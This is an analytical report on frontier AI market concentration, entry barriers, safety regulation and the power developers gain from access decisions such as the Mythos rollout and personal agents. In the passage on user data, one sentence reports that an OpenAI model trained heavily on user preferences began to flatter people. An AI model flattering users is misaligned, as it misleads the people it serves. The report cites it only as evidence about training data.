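# Entrenchment of Frontier AI Companies as a Harm in Itself

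## Frontier firms, newcomers and what entrenchment means

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Such a company is entrenched when rivals cannot realistically take away its position, whatever it does. Lawmakers who want safer AI often propose rules that make advanced models more expensive to build, and an expense that a large company absorbs easily can keep a small one out. A rule may therefore improve safety and also entrench today's leaders. The usual complaint about entrenched companies is that they charge too much. Other complaints concern the power these companies hold and who is left to check it, and would apply even if the models were cheap.

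### Who builds the most capable models

In December 2026, three American companies lead the field: Anthropic with its Claude models, OpenAI with ChatGPT and Google with Gemini. Meta caught up in October when it released Muse Wonder, its first frontier model according to *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026). SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok, is a borderline case, with an AI business that is small but growing fast. In October, 6.3% of the payments company Ramp's American business customers paid SpaceX for AI, up 2.2 percentage points from the month before, compared with 44.8% for Anthropic and 40.6% for OpenAI, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

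Observers disagree about which companies will be in the race. Kharazian expected a three-way race between Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. Three weeks later, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, picked Anthropic and Google, arguing that OpenAI's losses will make it hard to raise money on the stock market.

A larger and less stable group of developers, many of them Chinese, follows the leaders. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese developers taking turns near the top, compared with three leading developers in the United States. Many of the Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that one such model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 from the Beijing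 start-up Moonshot, had prompted analysts to predict a narrower gap with the United States within weeks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that by August Kimi K3 and another open model, GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open-weight models took to reach scores the frontier had reached earlier. On December 3, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These figures may understate the gap, because tests by the firm Artificial Analysis suggest that the Chinese open models are weaker than earlier estimates implied, according to VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026). Open models also account for 19% of businesses' AI usage but only 4% of their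 AI spending, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026).

In this report, an incumbent is a company already established at the frontier, and an entrant is one that has newly arrived there or is trying to. Meta and Moonshot are both entrants by this definition, even though Meta is among the largest companies in the world.

Any entrant needs a great deal of money. Pejic argues that in frontier AI, cash often turns directly into better models, and Anthropic raised $107 billion from its stock market debut and the accompanying private share sale. The money has to buy scarce inputs. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that three cloud providers hold 63% of the market for rented computing and that one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging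 that joins an accelerator's logic to its memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Electricity is also a constraint, since a new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid. Google is better placed than most because it designs its own AI chips and owns a cloud business.

### Concentration is not entrenchment

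Concentration is how much of a market a few companies hold at one moment. Competition authorities measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each company's percentage share and adds up the results. Suppose four developers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market. Then the index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

One company with the whole market would score 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, here about 3.3. American agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its score is above 1,800.

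In that market, the index would be 3,000 every year for ten years whether the same company held its 40% share throughout or the four companies traded places every January, in which case one year's leader may have only 10% the next. A high index therefore doesn't show that the leader is entrenched. A low index can also mislead. If a government issued only ten permanent licences and each holder kept a tenth of the market, the index would be 1,000, well below the agencies' line, even though no outsider could ever enter.

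The index does not measure contestability, which is how easily a newcomer could enter and take business from incumbents. Entrenchment is the absence of contestability, so whether a leader is entrenched depends on what would happen if it slackened. A company that has led for ten years by always making the best model is not entrenched if it would lose its customers after one careless year. A long lead is therefore only weak evidence of entrenchment, and the short history of frontier AI is weaker evidence still.

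How concentrated the AI market appears depends heavily on what one counts. The two spending figures below are sums of the squared shares that Menlo Ventures gives for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, leaving out smaller companies. The other figures are Akimitsu's.

| Market | Index |
|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 |
| Model usage on the OpenRouter platform, July 2026 | 1,149 |
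| Cloud infrastructure, 2025 | 1,410 |
| Business spending on model access, 2025 | 2,770 |
| Business spending on model access, 2026 | 4,067 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu concludes from his figures that the model market is the least concentrated part of the supply chain and that public debate is focused on the wrong part. He is right that chips are more concentrated. His figures for models are less convincing, because a count of releases gives an obscure model the same weight as Claude, and OpenRouter is a single platform on which Chinese open-weight models did about 66% of the business. Measured by spending, the model market is about as concentrated as the market for memory chips. The spending figures also have faults. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its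 count misses much of what Google sells bundled into its office software and cloud services, as Pejic points out.

Anthropic's share of business customers' spending rose from 40 to 55% in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 27 to 31% and Google's fell from 21 to 9%. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) judged OpenAI the clear leader as of mid-2023, so first place among business customers has changed hands while concentration was high. But they named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the main producers of frontier models, the same three as today, and a group can be entrenched even when none of its members is. Meta's arrival is evidence against this kind of group entrenchment, though Meta is hardly a typical newcomer, and the Chinese developers are stronger evidence against it.

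*AI and the Economy* (2026) argues from history that market dominance is rarely permanent. Vipra and Korinek see a tendency towards natural monopoly in the most capable models, which cost a great deal to train but little to run for each additional customer.

### The ordinary economic harm

The standard argument against market power is that a seller without rivals raises prices and sells less. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) apply this argument to AI by modeling a country that buys its AI from a single foreign supplier. The supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit of AI and an access fee that every client company must pay to use any. Companies in one sector adopt AI and stop employing unskilled workers, who move to the other sector and drive down wages there.

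Both fees hurt, by different routes. A higher usage fee raises the adopting companies' costs, which they pass on to customers. A higher access fee means that fewer companies can cover their fixed costs, so customers have less to choose from. The money from both leaves the country. Athey and Scott Morton put the effects into one formula for the country's welfare with AI, relative to its welfare without:

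(m₀ / m₁)^α × (F / (F + φ))^(α/(σ−1)) × (Y₁ / Y₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the adopting sector's unit costs before and after AI, Y₀ and Y₁ are national income before and after, and α is the sector's share of household spending. F is a fixed fee that each company in the sector already pays at home, φ is the AI supplier's access fee, and σ measures how readily customers switch between products. If the sector accounts for half of all spending, σ is 3, and the access fee equals the domestic fee, the middle term is 0.84. Lost variety alone would then reduce the country's welfare by 16%, and AI would have to cut costs or raise incomes enough to offset that loss.

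Displaced workers can suffer what the paper calls a "double harm". They lose wages when AI arrives, and lose again when its price rises. In a textbook trade model, some employers go back to hiring people when a machine becomes more expensive. In the paper's model, a company either adopts AI or does not, so a slightly higher fee brings back no jobs but still makes goods more expensive. A monopolist will typically raise its fees until clients are barely willing to adopt, and if a regulator caps one fee, the monopolist will raise the other.

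The model assumes a monopolist whose profits go abroad, which fits a country that imports AI much better than it fits the United States. Current prices also don't look like a monopoly's. Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens, the chunks of text by which developers bill, fell 21% in a month. Open-weight models are probably part of the reason. Patience says they can set the price without a large market share, and Athey and Scott Morton themselves expect open models and fast followers to constrain incumbents. The economic harm is thus mostly a forecast of what would happen if those followers dropped out, and a rule that drove them out could cause that harm.

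### How safety rules entered the argument

A cost-raising rule is a tax, liability rule, licence or safety duty that makes building advanced AI more expensive. The dispute over how such rules affect competition goes back to May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for a new agency to license the most capable systems. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he proposed licensing or registration for anyone developing or releasing models above a capability threshold, with testing before release. Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023) reported that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, soon backed licences too, while smaller companies and researchers feared they could not afford to comply. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, told the Washington Examiner that start-ups might lack the time and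 cash for the legal process.

OpenAI had an answer to this in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published the same month. It wanted smaller firms and open-source projects to be exempt from licences and audits as long as their models stayed below a high threshold. The exemption would protect many developers, but a newcomer would face the full requirements just as it became good enough to compete with the incumbents.

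Tom Wheeler, who as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission had run the largest licensing programme he knew of, made a harsher criticism. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he calls a licence an act of exclusion and recalls how holders of broadcasting licences turned their economic power into political power and weakened their public duties. The parallel is imperfect because two stations cannot share a frequency, so some applicants must be refused, whereas an AI agency could license every applicant that met the standard. Wheeler still wants more oversight of AI, with binding standards and a dedicated regulator.

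Others use the same objection to argue for less regulation. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", in a speech quoted by the R Street Institute. Altman too had moved away from his licensing proposal by the time he returned to the Senate. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Altman now opposed all meaningful regulation. Whether Altman had wanted licences for safety or for advantage matters little here, because a rule's effect on entrants depends on what it costs them to comply.

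### Two senses of "harm in itself"

People who call entrenchment a harm in itself may mean either of two things. In the weak sense, entrenchment is a separate harm that a rule can cause, to be weighed against the rule's benefits. For example, a licence requirement might prevent some accidents but also permanently limit the world to three developers, and an assessment of the requirement should count both effects. On this view, entrenchment is bad only because of its consequences, so it wouldn't count against a rule if it led to nothing bad.

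In the strong sense, unaccountable power is wrong even when its holder uses it well. Someone who holds this view would object even to a sole frontier developer that charged little, took great care over safety and never bullied anyone, because everybody else would depend on that company's goodwill. Wheeler, in *The empty national AI policy framework*, comes close to this position when he asks who should set the rules for AI, the people who already hold power over it or democratic bodies that the public can hold to account. The strong view doesn't depend on a forecast of bad outcomes. But it is hard to explain on this view how more competitors would help, since five companies can be as unaccountable as one, and its natural remedy may be public control.

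Apart from high prices, critics allege five harms:

- The owners of the most capable models gain power over governments and businesses that cannot do without them, which amounts to domination: being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not it is used.
- External evaluators, the outside bodies that test a developer's models or inspect its safety practices, lose bargaining power when they have only a few developers to ask for access.
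- Safety ideas that newcomers would have brought never arrive, and incumbents may not supply them because of the replacement effect, the weaker motive to innovate of a company whose new product displaces its own profits.
- Regulators who depend on a few companies for information and expertise become easier to sway, and the result may be regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public.
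- A single flaw can cause failures across the economy at once if most of it runs on the same two or three models.

Vipra and Korinek raised several of these in 2023. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) warned that concentration in more powerful AI could bring an unprecedented accumulation of power. They also saw a case for concentration. Competitors may race, cutting safety effort to reach a capability before their rivals, and a company with fewer rivals has less reason to do so. A small group might also find it easier to agree on pacing, or limits on how fast frontier capability advances. OpenAI suggested this idea in 2023, and it returned in 2026.

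## What makes a lead last and what ends it

Judging how far a safety rule entrenches the leading developers requires knowing how entrenched they would be without it. In a memo that leaked in May 2023, a senior Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any significant barrier against newcomers. Vipra and Korinek replied that the barriers at the frontier were high. In their 2024 revision, they expected a two-tier market in which a few well-funded companies would make the most capable models and have some power over prices, while many others competed fiercely to sell weaker models.

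### Training costs

A developer pays only once to train a model, however many customers the model later serves. If training costs $1 billion, that is $10 per customer for a company with 100 million customers and $100 for one with ten million, so the larger company can charge less and still break even. The same model can also correct prose, check computer code and plan holidays, which spreads the cost over more uses.

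An industry is a natural monopoly when one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. In symbols, C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C(Q) is the cost of producing quantity Q, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the two companies' outputs. If two developers each train a $1 billion model to answer the same questions, they spend $1 billion more than one developer would.

When Vipra and Korinek wrote, training costs at the frontier had grown about 3.1-fold a year for 15 years, and Google's Gemini, released in December 2023, had cost an estimated $630 million. They thought a trillion-dollar model by the end of the decade was "not inconceivable". Costs may since have fallen behind that trend. The trend implies about $4 billion for a model released in August 2025, but Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, cite speculation that GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, cost closer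 to $1 billion.

### Chips, cloud computing and data

When a developer reserves a cloud provider's computing for years ahead, newcomers have less to rent. In early 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and Google was Anthropic's preferred one, and Vipra and Korinek warned that such contracts could shut out entrants. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) quotes Gail Slater, former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, on another danger, that a dominant cloud provider will give its own AI products better prices or preferential access to computing. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will gain whichever developer wins, because all developers need more and more computing and the cloud companies can absorb losses in the meantime.

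Long contracts can also hurt a leader. A company that has promised to buy years of computing power must pay for it even if its model falls behind, while an entrant can rent newer chips at the current market price.

User data could in principle make a small lead grow. More users generate more data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more users. Large technology companies also hold searches, emails and videos that nobody else can train on. Latecomers also have a harder time collecting text that earlier companies already have. In one count that Vipra and Korinek cite, 79% of American news sites had blocked the program OpenAI uses to collect text.

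Goldstein and Salib think user data now matters much less. Developers improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer and training strengthens the reasoning behind the successful ones. This requires good problems and simulated settings, which a developer's engineers can build. Too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models began to flatter people. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data might become important again if models have to learn physical trades by directing people on the job. Records of AI agents doing real office work might be another exception.

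### Distribution and acquisitions

Many people use AI inside a product they already have. Google and Microsoft have built models into their office software, and Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, add that companies can also reach users through search engines, browsers, app stores and voice assistants. They argue that Congress let large companies concentrate these older markets by never dealing with the markets' problems. A newcomer with a better model must persuade people to leave the default, and businesses that have built software around one model must pay to switch. But this advantage has limits. Google owns a search engine, a browser and an app store, yet its share of business spending on models fell by more than half in a year, at least outside its bundled products.

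An incumbent can also buy a potential rival or the channels rivals use to reach customers. Vipra and Korinek reported that large technology companies, wary of merger reviews, were investing in AI start-ups instead of buying them. They also warned that undoing a merger often comes too late because the buyer already has the target's intellectual property.

In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* (2026) reports that the deal followed a series of acquisitions in the industry. Nvidia put the price at $12.93 billion and said that more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualized revenue, which Estrada (2026) takes as a sign that Nvidia is paying for the site's strategic position. HotHardware's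 *It's Official* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia a year earlier, and quotes his view that "concentration of power is the biggest risk in AI".

The Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a basic distribution point for AI and use it against rivals, as Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The department is also examining whether Nvidia tried to avoid a merger review by structuring its $20 billion deal with the chip start-up Groq as a technology license and the hiring of Groq's top executives. 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, adds that officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. France's competition authority said in July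 that its long investigation of Nvidia was almost complete, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*.

The European Union would not normally review the Hugging Face purchase, because at least two of the companies in a deal must each have more than €250 million in turnover there. It did review Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, another company below the threshold, and Nvidia challenged that review in court. Bologa expects a ruling in December. Ten civil society organizations have asked European authorities to investigate the Hugging Face deal. They fear that Europe will come to depend on one company's chips instead of a few companies' models.

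That harm seems more likely than the suppression of open-weight models. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies train and run models, so it has good reason to keep Hugging Face widely used. It has promised that the site will support every model builder and that users will not need Nvidia hardware, but it did not say for how long. Nvidia also owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so its interests are mixed.

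### AI that speeds up research

AI that speeds up its owner's research could do more than anything else to make a lead permanent. Vipra and Korinek imagine a developer whose model can improve itself without human help. They expect its lead to compound until it has a large monopoly.

Such a snowball would require more than a research speedup that followers also get once their models are as good. Suppose that research goes twice as fast at any company that has a model of a certain quality, and that the leader gets one six months before a follower does. During those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in a year, so the gap in capability doubles by the time the follower gets its own model of that quality. But the follower then speeds up too, and still reaches each later milestone six months after the leader.

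The delay itself grows only if the leader has an advantage that the follower doesn't get by reaching the same level. Extra revenue to spend on chips could be such an advantage, and so could secrecy. Vipra and Korinek note that Google began to withhold important details of its models after ChatGPT appeared. The delay could shrink if followers can rent the leader's model and use it in their own research.

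### When a rule keeps an entrant out

A company deciding whether to enter the market compares the margins it expects to earn, meaning revenue minus the cost of running its model, with the cost of building the model. If it expects $2.0 billion in margins and must spend $1.8 billion to build the model, entry is worth $200 million. Now suppose that a safety rule imposes the same fixed compliance cost on every developer, and that an incumbent earns $20 billion in margins.

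| Compliance cost | Entrant's gain from entering | Cost as a share of the incumbent's margins |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200m | 0% |
| $50m | $150m | 0.25% |
| $300m | −$100m | 1.5% |

The company still enters if compliance costs $50 million, but stays out if it costs $300 million. The incumbent can easily absorb either cost and may even profit from the higher one. If half of the entrant's $2.0 billion would have come out of the incumbent's margins, keeping the entrant out saves the incumbent $1 billion, or $700 million after paying for compliance.

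A delay in approval can hurt an entrant as much as a fee. If the entrant's $2.0 billion would come in evenly over the 20 months before its model goes out of date, a three-month delay costs it $300 million. An incumbent waiting for approval of a new model can keep selling its old one.

If the model cost $2.1 billion to build, the company would stay out with or without the rule, so the rule would add no entrenchment. A critic should therefore blame a rule only for the entry it prevents, not for entry that training costs, cloud contracts or the other causes would have prevented anyway. If only four developers would have survived without a licensing rule, comparing the three that remain under it with an imagined market of twenty overstates its effect. But an already concentrated market doesn't excuse the rule, since the fourth developer may matter a great deal. How much a rule adds to entrenchment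 depends on how many potential entrants are close to the point where entry stops being worthwhile, and on whether its design reduces their compliance costs.

### The evidence that leads end

The ranking of developers has changed a lot in less than three years. In February 2024 Vipra and Korinek ranked seven leading developers by their best model's score on a test of general knowledge. OpenAI and Google scored about 90%, and Anthropic came sixth with 78.5%. OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI and Microsoft, took 69% of spending on generative AI in 2023, while Anthropic was grouped under "others". Anthropic now takes more than half of what businesses spend on access to models. Entrants also often fail. Mistral, Inflection and 01.AI, the start-ups that ranked between Google and Anthropic in 2024, are not at the frontier today.

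Goldstein and Salib count four companies that had a plausible claim to the best model within a span of two or three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Meta has since reached the frontier. Goldstein and Salib also point to a drop in prices during 2025, when OpenAI replaced a model that cost $10 per million input tokens with a better one that cost $1.25. Prices were still falling in 2026.

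Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. The cost of training a model to a given level halves about every eight months as methods improve. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a slightly weaker model costs far less. If doubling performance takes a thousand times as much computing, then under the power law they describe, a company that spends a tenth as much as the leader still gets 79% of the performance. They compare this with railways. If the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, a second railway could have undercut the first within a few years.

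Followers save less by waiting than the essay suggests. At the rate it gives, a company that waits six months to match a model still pays 59% of what the leader paid, and would have to wait about 27 months to pay a tenth. The essay's example also involves a long wait. GPT-4 cost over $100 million, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a better model for about $5 million, but more than two years after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4. The $5 million also excludes the research that made the cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that others can now copy DeepSeek's methods, which is true as long as developers keep publishing their methods.

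Staying close to a moving frontier is harder than matching an old model. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training costs for the largest models double every eight months. At that rate, the costs of a follower that stays six months behind would also double every eight months. It would pay less than the leader each time but need ever more money to keep its place.

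Today's best open-weight model is about three months behind the frontier. How much this lag matters depends on what customers will pay to avoid the wait. Businesses seem willing to pay a lot, since open models account for a much smaller share of their AI spending than of their AI work. The leaders may therefore keep most of the revenue even if their lead is short. But a short lead still limits what they can charge for tasks that open models can do, and it gives customers an alternative if a leader becomes careless.

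Goldstein and Salib also answer the complaint about fixed costs. They argue that these costs should be judged against the size of the market, and that $1 billion for training is small beside the $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2025. But training is only part of what a frontier developer must spend to keep up. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies lose money, and they attribute the losses mostly to research and growth. If a newcomer has to match the research as well, competing costs much more than one training run.

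Goldstein and Salib conclude that the best response to market power in AI is to do nothing for now. In their view, today's concentration might be close to ideal, because temporary profits reward innovation and followers soon compete them away. This is a good answer to the argument that training costs and user data make monopoly inevitable. It does not settle whether today's leaders are entrenched, because the essay deliberately sets aside chips, cloud computing and the ways a company can use control of one part of the supply chain to gain an advantage in another. Goldstein and Salib also do not think competition would make the developers weak. In one scenario, four companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue and are still immensely powerful with profit margins of only 1%.

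### Four possible markets

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) considers the market's structure unsettled and describes four forms it could take, depending on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains most among AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Makers of applications and owners of distribution |
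| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general uses | Low | Companies with proprietary data in a particular field |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier developers |

According to Gahntz, only Big AI, one of his four scenarios, would justify the high valuations of today's frontier developers. He sees a risk of excessive concentration in all four, though in different parts of the supply chain, and expects chip and computing providers to win in each.

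The same safety rule would affect entry differently in each of these markets. In Big AI, an entrant might be billions of dollars short of breaking even, so a $300 million compliance cost would change nothing. In Generic AI, where building a good model is cheap, that cost could be the largest obstacle a newcomer faces. It would also be a large burden in Specialized Frontiers if it applied to models that serve only one field, because each field brings in less money to cover it. In Brent Crude AI, rivals sell nearly the same product at thin margins, so even a modest cost could decide whether another company enters. A rule can therefore add the most entrenchment in markets that would otherwise be fairly open, and a government that wrongly expects Big AI may underestimate this harm.

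### What a crash would do

A fall in investment could remove competitors faster than any rule. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those in the railroad industry could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. American railroad construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896 (Fortune, 2026), and spending peaked in the early 1870s at nearly 5% of the country's output.

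Companies that depend on outside money would suffer most in a crash. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of profits from other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on investors, although Anthropic has a large reserve from its stock market debut. So a crash could entrench a different group of companies from today's leaders. It would also push more entrants below the line in the earlier example, because their expected margins would fall while a fixed compliance cost stayed the same.

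Crashes sometimes leave behind things that newcomers can use. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that an AI crash would probably not spread benefits as widely as earlier cycles did, because the conditions that made that possible are missing. It suggests that research on open-weight models could be the exception. People who had already downloaded a model could keep using it after its developer failed, but someone would have to pay to train the next one.

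### How to recognize a lasting lead

The most direct evidence of entrenchment would be a leader that released a poor model or raised its prices and kept its customers anyway. Google's loss of business customers suggests that buyers still switch. Observers could also compare the price of work that open-weight models can do with the price of work that only frontier models can do. A company with a temporary lead should be able to charge high prices for a task for a few months, until followers catch up. If the high prices lasted longer with each generation of models, the lead would be growing more entrenched.

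Followers' lag is informative only as a trend, and measuring it in time alone is not enough. As the example of faster research showed, a follower can stay six months behind while the gap in capability doubles. A steady lag with a widening capability gap would suggest that AI is speeding up research for everyone. If the lag grew as well, the leader would probably have an advantage that followers cannot copy. The length of chip and cloud contracts also matters, because capacity that an incumbent has reserved for ten years is a bigger obstacle than capacity that returns to the market next year.

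Entry by a start-up such as Moonshot is better evidence of an open market than entry by Meta or SpaceX, which could draw on wealth from other businesses. If start-ups stopped trying to reach the frontier before a new safety rule was under discussion, the rule could hardly be the cause. It would be the likelier explanation if several had raised the money and then dropped their plans when they saw the cost of compliance. Before proposing a rule, a regulator needs to record who is planning to enter, so that it can later tell these cases apart.

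## The power that comes with control of the most capable models

Even if a frontier developer charges low prices, it makes decisions that affect other people. It chooses who may use its model, which requests the model refuses, what values the model learns in training and which abilities to keep for internal use. Every software company makes choices like these, but they matter more when the product can find unknown weaknesses in a bank's computer systems. How much power these choices give a developer depends largely on whether people it turns away can get much the same thing from another developer.

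### What a developer decides

Anthropic offers its most capable model in two versions. Claude Fable is for general use, while Claude Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, is available only to organizations that Anthropic has vetted. In Fable, smaller AI systems called classifiers detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. When Anthropic tightened them in June, they began to block more routine coding work. One company makes this tradeoff for everyone who uses the model, though it may well be worth making.

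Users normally see a notice when a classifier blocks a request and a weaker model answers instead. But when Fable launched on June 9, users suspected of distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) got the weaker model without a notice. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts that AI researchers accused Anthropic of misleading people and hampering open-source work, and that the company apologized and made the safeguard visible two days later. Distillation is one way trailing developers catch up cheaply, so a safeguard against copying dangerous abilities also protected Anthropic's lead.

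Values are harder to observe than refusals. In OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, the company's rules outrank instructions from business customers and users. When hundreds of millions of people use one model, a small change in its training alters the answers they all get. Governments have an interest in models' values too. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in June that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

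A developer can also keep its best model for its own use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October stock market filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. A model that speeds up research could be worth more to its developer in internal use than on sale. Outsiders have little chance to object to internal use because they may not know about it.

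### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says it had already found thousands of previously unknown ones in critical infrastructure. Attackers and defenders can both use such flaws, but defenders need time to write and install repairs, so Anthropic gave them access first. It gave access to eleven launch partners (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks) and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

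Critics objected that a company had chosen who would be protected from the danger first, though few denied the danger itself. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio found it deeply concerning that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* observes that under Project Glasswing, Anthropic decides who gets a model like this. No outside body set the criteria, and an organization that Anthropic left out had nowhere to appeal.

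Some of the chosen partners had business ties to Anthropic. Amazon had agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in the company and gained privileged access to its models (von Thun, 2023, *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*). Nvidia owns a stake in Anthropic, and Google supplies the company with computing power. These partners also run software that much of the world depends on, so an impartial committee might have picked them too, but an outsider can't tell which reason mattered. Even a sincere rule such as "defenders first" leaves political questions open. To an American company, the obvious defenders are the firms whose products Americans use, while another country might have put its own cybersecurity agency first.

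The White House soon opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos access to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The reported reason was a shortage of computing power, but Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The company later added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for the newest version through verification programs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

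OpenAI had meanwhile chosen a different policy for its own cybersecurity models. The Next Web describes it as broad access for users who verify their identity. Anthropic's later programs look more like this than Project Glasswing did. Competition may have pushed Anthropic in that direction, or it may have become less worried as defenders repaired their software. Either way, a security team that Anthropic turned down in the spring could ask OpenAI for access instead.

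Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable, and Fable still blocked the most sensitive cybersecurity work. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by six to nine months, which would make an open model with Mythos's abilities available within a year. It concludes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but that it set a precedent less friendly companies could exploit. In a contestable market, rivals eventually end any such restriction, whether or not that is safe. An entrenched developer could restrict access for as long as it liked and decide whom to favor each time it built a new model.

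### Agents as a gateway to other businesses

A developer can also gain power over businesses that never buy a model from it. Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents, which shop, make bookings and send messages for their users. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) argues that each company wants its agent to become the only interface people use to buy groceries, read news and deal with public services. The owner of a dominant agent could charge merchants high commissions, steer users towards its partners and use what it knows about each person to set the prices they see. It could also influence which political news people see.

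A company that controls an AI agent gets its power over a merchant from what the merchant would lose by refusing its terms. Take a grocer who, for every $100 of sales, pays $75 for goods and $20 for rent and wages, and keeps $5. Suppose $40 of those sales come through the agent, and the company demands a 10% commission on them. Paying the $4 leaves the grocer a profit of $1. If refusing means losing all $40 of sales, the grocer takes in $60, spends $45 on goods and $20 on rent and wages, and loses $5, so it is better to pay. But if three quarters of those customers would order some other way, refusing leaves sales of $90 and a profit of $2.50, and the grocer can turn the demand down.

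Colville accepts that the danger is lower while users can easily change agents. He doubts that this will last, because the companies entering the market already own the products agents need to work with. He counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products linked to their assistants. The company that controls access to these products need not have the best model, since one with a popular phone operating system and a merely good agent might do better than a frontier developer without such a system. A safety rule that drove out small frontier developers would remove some alternatives, but people's email, calendars and payment accounts may do more to keep them from switching agents.

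### Who controls the developers

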